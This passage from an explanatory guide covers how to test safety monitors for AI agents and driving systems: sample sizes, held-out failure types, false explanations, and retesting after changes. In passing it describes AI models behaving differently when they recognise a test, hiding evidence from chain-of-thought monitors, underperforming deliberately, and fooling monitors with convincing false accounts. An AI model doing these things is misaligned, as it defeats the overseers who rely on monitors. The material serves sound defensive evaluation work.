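The designer should also test the stronger monitor without the chain of thought. If it catches 86% of the unsafe runs from the commands alone, the designer can meet the same target by paying for a better monitor instead of asking the supplier for the chain of thought.

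*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) rescored most of its cases with two other models and two differently structured sets of instructions to check that its results didn't depend on one monitor. It also had people label 120 cases without knowing the original monitor's verdicts, and their labels matched those verdicts 88.3% of the time.

### Failures that nobody used in development

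Developers usually tune a monitor on the failures they know about. To estimate how well it will detect others, a tester can hold back whole categories of failure. For example, the developers might build the monitor using agents that weaken passwords or disable backups, and the tester might evaluate it on agents that redirect network traffic. Holding back a random tenth of the password cases would be a much easier test.

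Comparing the monitor's performance with and without the chain of thought is especially useful when testing it on a new category of failure. Commands that weaken a password look nothing like commands that redirect traffic, so a monitor tuned on one category's commands may do badly on the other's. The chain of thought may describe both as ways to let an outsider in. If so, the reasoning could help a great deal on new failures even if it adds little on familiar ones. It could instead help more on familiar failures if the monitor has learned the typical wording of one group of agents. Averaging the results over all categories would hide either pattern.

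### What the number of cases can support

A monitor that catches all 300 unsafe cases in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If that rate is m, the probability of catching 300 independent cases in a row is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. After n cases without a miss, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

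| Miss rate to rule out | Unsafe cases needed with no misses | Unsafe cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The pedestrian monitor was allowed to miss 5% of encounters in each listed condition, so each condition needs at least 59 encounters of its own, and more if the monitor misses any. By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 31,500 safe runs without a false alarm to support the agent monitor's false-alarm limit of 0.0095%.

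Very small tests provide very little evidence of how often a monitor misses unsafe cases. Guan and colleagues report results on outcome questions with as few as three unsafe cases. A monitor that caught all three could still have a true miss rate of up to 63%.

The cases must also be independent. If the tester makes 300 cases by rewording ten scenarios 30 times each, the monitor may get all 30 versions of a scenario right or wrong together. In the worst case, the test has only ten independent cases, and ten cases without a miss only show that the miss rate is below 26%. The tester can account for this by resampling whole scenarios instead of single cases when calculating the uncertainty. McNemar's test needs a similar correction because it treats every case as independent.

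#### Rare and staged failures

If one agent run in 10,000 is unsafe, collecting 300 unsafe runs would take about three million real runs, and someone would have to identify the unsafe ones. Testers therefore stage failures, for example by instructing an agent to commit sabotage or by simulating a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars.

The limit of 1% then applies only to failures like the staged ones. Suppose such failures make up 90% of real ones, and the monitor misses 1% of them but half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Staging another 3,000 cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, but staging a few dozen of a new kind might.

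Bensalem and colleagues want a guarantee that, with probability greater than 1 − δ, a learned system's error is at most ε on the inputs it will meet in operation. In the example of 300 cases, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. They also caution that photorealistic simulated images can still differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. A tester who uses simulated pedestrians should therefore also run a smaller set of real recordings and check that the monitor does about as well on them.

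### An irrelevant or false explanation

Adding an explanation changes the information a monitor has, but it also lengthens the input and may reassure the reader simply by being there. To separate these effects, the tester can replace the explanation with an irrelevant or false one of the same length.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, ran a similar test on language models that check physics solutions. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three leading models and had eight monitors look for errors. Giving the monitors the correct final answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, and the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught rose by 30 percentage points. But the monitors showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty argument. They seem to have been comparing answers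 more than checking the physics.

Yeadon and colleagues then left the faulty solutions unchanged but gave seven of the monitors each solution's own wrong answer, labelled as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share flagged when the monitors had no answer. They also gave the monitors a false answer alongside sound solutions. The share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new alarms the monitor reported a mistake in the middle of the argument.

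In another control, they asked the monitors to reconsider their first verdict without giving them any new information. A tester who shows a monitor the commands first and the explanation later needs this control too, because a second look might improve the verdict by itself.

For the sabotage monitor, the tester could use four versions of each unsafe run. (The figures are again invented.)

| Text supplied with the commands | Unsafe runs caught |
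|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The agent's own reasoning | 85% |
| Reasoning from an unrelated run, same length | 75% |
| A false account of a routine repair, same length | 52% |

Most of the 11-point gain, from 74% to 85%, comes from what the reasoning says, because unrelated text of the same length adds only one point. The last row shows the danger of relying on the text. If a share q of unsafe runs came with a convincing false account, the monitor would catch 85(1 − q) + 52q per cent of unsafe runs. When q is one third, this falls to 74%, the rate without the reasoning, and when q is higher, the monitor would do better without it.

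The tester should also include safe runs with false accounts that make them sound harmful. A monitor that flags these runs is, too, relying on the text without checking it against the commands.

#### Human readers

Reviewers remember cases they have seen, so each reviewer should see each case only once, with a randomly chosen version of the explanation. The tester then compares how often reviewers dismiss correct alarms and false alarms with each version. If reviewers accept an irrelevant explanation as readily as a real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not its content.

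Reviewers should have the same time and instructions they would have at work. Telling them that some explanations are false would make them more suspicious than usual. The number of reviewers limits what the test can show, because some people dismiss far more alarms than others. Ten people who each review 20 cases provide less evidence than 200 people who review one case each.

### From detection to safety

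A monitor can detect most errors and still prevent few accidents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take account of what happens after an alarm. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is, and M a score for how much of its job the system gets done. Averaged over all the test cases:

safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

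residual hazard = S with a perfect learned system − S with the monitor

availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard without a monitor. Availability cost is needed because a monitor that flags every input makes the learned system safe but useless, as Bensalem and colleagues observe.

Guerin and colleagues applied these measures to a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Its monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if an object suddenly appeared in the detector's output. They ran the scenario 53 times with different faults in the images, such as smoke, glare and missing pixels, and scored the results in two ways.

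| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good by the first method. The detector made errors in 24.7% of the images, and the monitor caught about three quarters of them while flagging 9% of the correct images. It looks poor by the second method, in which 15% of the runs without the monitor ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because the car stayed stopped after any alarm, so one early false alarm could stop it for most of a run. The safety result is based on only about eight accidents, so the monitor could easily have prevented a quarter or three quarters of them instead of half.

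False alarms can also cause harm. In another of their examples, a drone that has lost track of its position looks for a safe place to land. The monitor examines each possible landing zone in more detail and rejects any that seems to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe zones it rejected, but only 34% when scored on where the drone would land, because it sometimes rejected the only good zone.

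Detection rates also don't measure how much damage each failure does. A monitor that catches 190 of 200 data leaks has a true positive rate of 95%. If those 190 leaks would have cost £1,000 each and the ten it missed cost £1 million each, it has prevented only about 2% of the damage. An alarm that comes after the data has gone may count as a detection even though it prevents nothing. The with-and-without comparison should also include the three safety measures, since an explanation could improve detection but delay the response.

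### Uncertain labels

A test can't establish a 1% miss rate if 5% of the labels are wrong. If ten of 200 runs labeled "unsafe" were harmless, a perfect monitor would not flag them, and the tester would record a 5% miss rate.

Labels on hard material are often doubtful. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 published physics questions and found that the official answer to 16 of them was wrong or physically impossible. They then had the solutions labelled separately by physicists and by a debate between language models. The two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both marked an error, they placed it at the same step only 51% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which method had produced each label.

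A tester can do the same and then calculate the results with and without the disputed cases. If the explanation helps only when the disputed cases are included, the result is weak. But the tester shouldn't simply drop these cases, because they may also be the hardest for the monitor.

Tests of influence can also overstate the effect they measure. Researchers first select questions on which a hint seems to change the model's answers, and some questions pass by luck. If the researchers then measure the effect on the same runs, it looks larger than it is. Guan and colleagues now select questions using 60% of the runs and measure the effect on the other 40%. In their earlier analysis, deliberate underperformance had seemed to become harder to monitor late in a training run. With the new method, too few questions passed the selection to report a result, and the apparent change turned out to be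 noise. In many of the cases they had counted as underperformance, the model had only made a mistake.

### Systems that recognise a test

OpenAI warns that tests could overestimate a model's safety if the model changes its reasoning when it knows it is being monitored. As described earlier, Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated. A tester can report results separately for runs in which the model mentions a test, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

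Tests are harder for a model to recognise when they are built from real jobs and use the same tools and file names. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* instead measures each model under two conditions. The first gives the model no instruction about hiding anything, to see what it tends to leave out by itself. The second explicitly tells it to hide the evidence, to see what it is able to leave out. If the monitor does well in both, it matters less whether the model recognised the test. If the monitor does well only in the first, the safety argument depends on the model not trying to hide anything.

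A pedestrian detector can't recognize that it is being tested, but it could still do better in the test than on the road if its developers trained it on images from the same simulator that the tester uses.

### The tested monitor and the one in use

Researchers often give a monitor more help than it would have in operation, as in the hint experiments. The monitor would probably do worse without this help, so its failures are more convincing, but its successes don't show that it would work in operation. Yeadon and colleagues' monitors did much better when given the correct answer, which nobody would have when using a model to solve a new problem.

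The final test should use the monitor exactly as it will run, with the same model, instructions, threshold, time limit and flow of information. If the monitor will receive only the last hour of a long session in operation, it should receive only that hour in the test. The tester can also stage failures in the live system and check whether an alarm reaches the right person in time, which would reveal a broken connection that an offline test can't detect.

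Customers may have to rely on the developer's test. Davies and Bearman point out that developers' published results come largely from private tests and configurations, which outsiders can't easily repeat. A customer can still run a smaller test, using its own safe runs to set the threshold and at least 59 staged failures of the kind it fears most.

### When to test again

Guerin and colleagues stress that their results hold only for a particular learned system in a particular setting. The table lists changes that should lead to a new test.

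| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained version of the learned system | The whole comparison, with runs produced by the new version |
| A new monitor model, set of instructions or threshold | Both error rates, on stored runs |
| Different information, such as summaries in place of raw reasoning | The with-and-without comparison for that information |
| A new setting, such as another city or new tools for an agent | The false positive rate on safe cases from the new setting, then misses on failures that could happen there |
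| A missed failure in operation | Misses on that failure and on variations of it |

Stored runs are not enough to test the monitor when the learned system changes, because the new version may fail in different ways, as in Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiment.

Training changes can also affect monitoring even when they seem unrelated to it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that flaws in what a developer rewards can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. It lists other possible causes, including graders that accidentally receive the chain of thought. If developers published the list of risky architectures that Redwood Research has proposed, a tester would know in advance which updates need a full test.

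A retest that finds no significant decline may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI accidentally let the chain of thought influence grading while training some of its models, and its analysis found no clear damage. Redwood Research replied in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence only put an upper limit on how much the chain of thought affected the grader. An effect too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect could still have been strong enough to do substantial damage during training.

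The test should therefore include enough unsafe runs to rule out a bigger decline than the requirement allows. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, as before, and the monitor catches 85% of 200 unsafe runs by the old model and 83% of 200 by the new one. The measured decline is 2 points, but the true decline could be as much as 9. To rule out a decline of more than 5 points at these rates, the tester would need about 1,150 unsafe runs from each model.

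Developers who use the same test cases after every change will gradually tune the monitor to those cases, even if they never train it on them. The tester should keep some cases that the developers never see, and replace any that become known.
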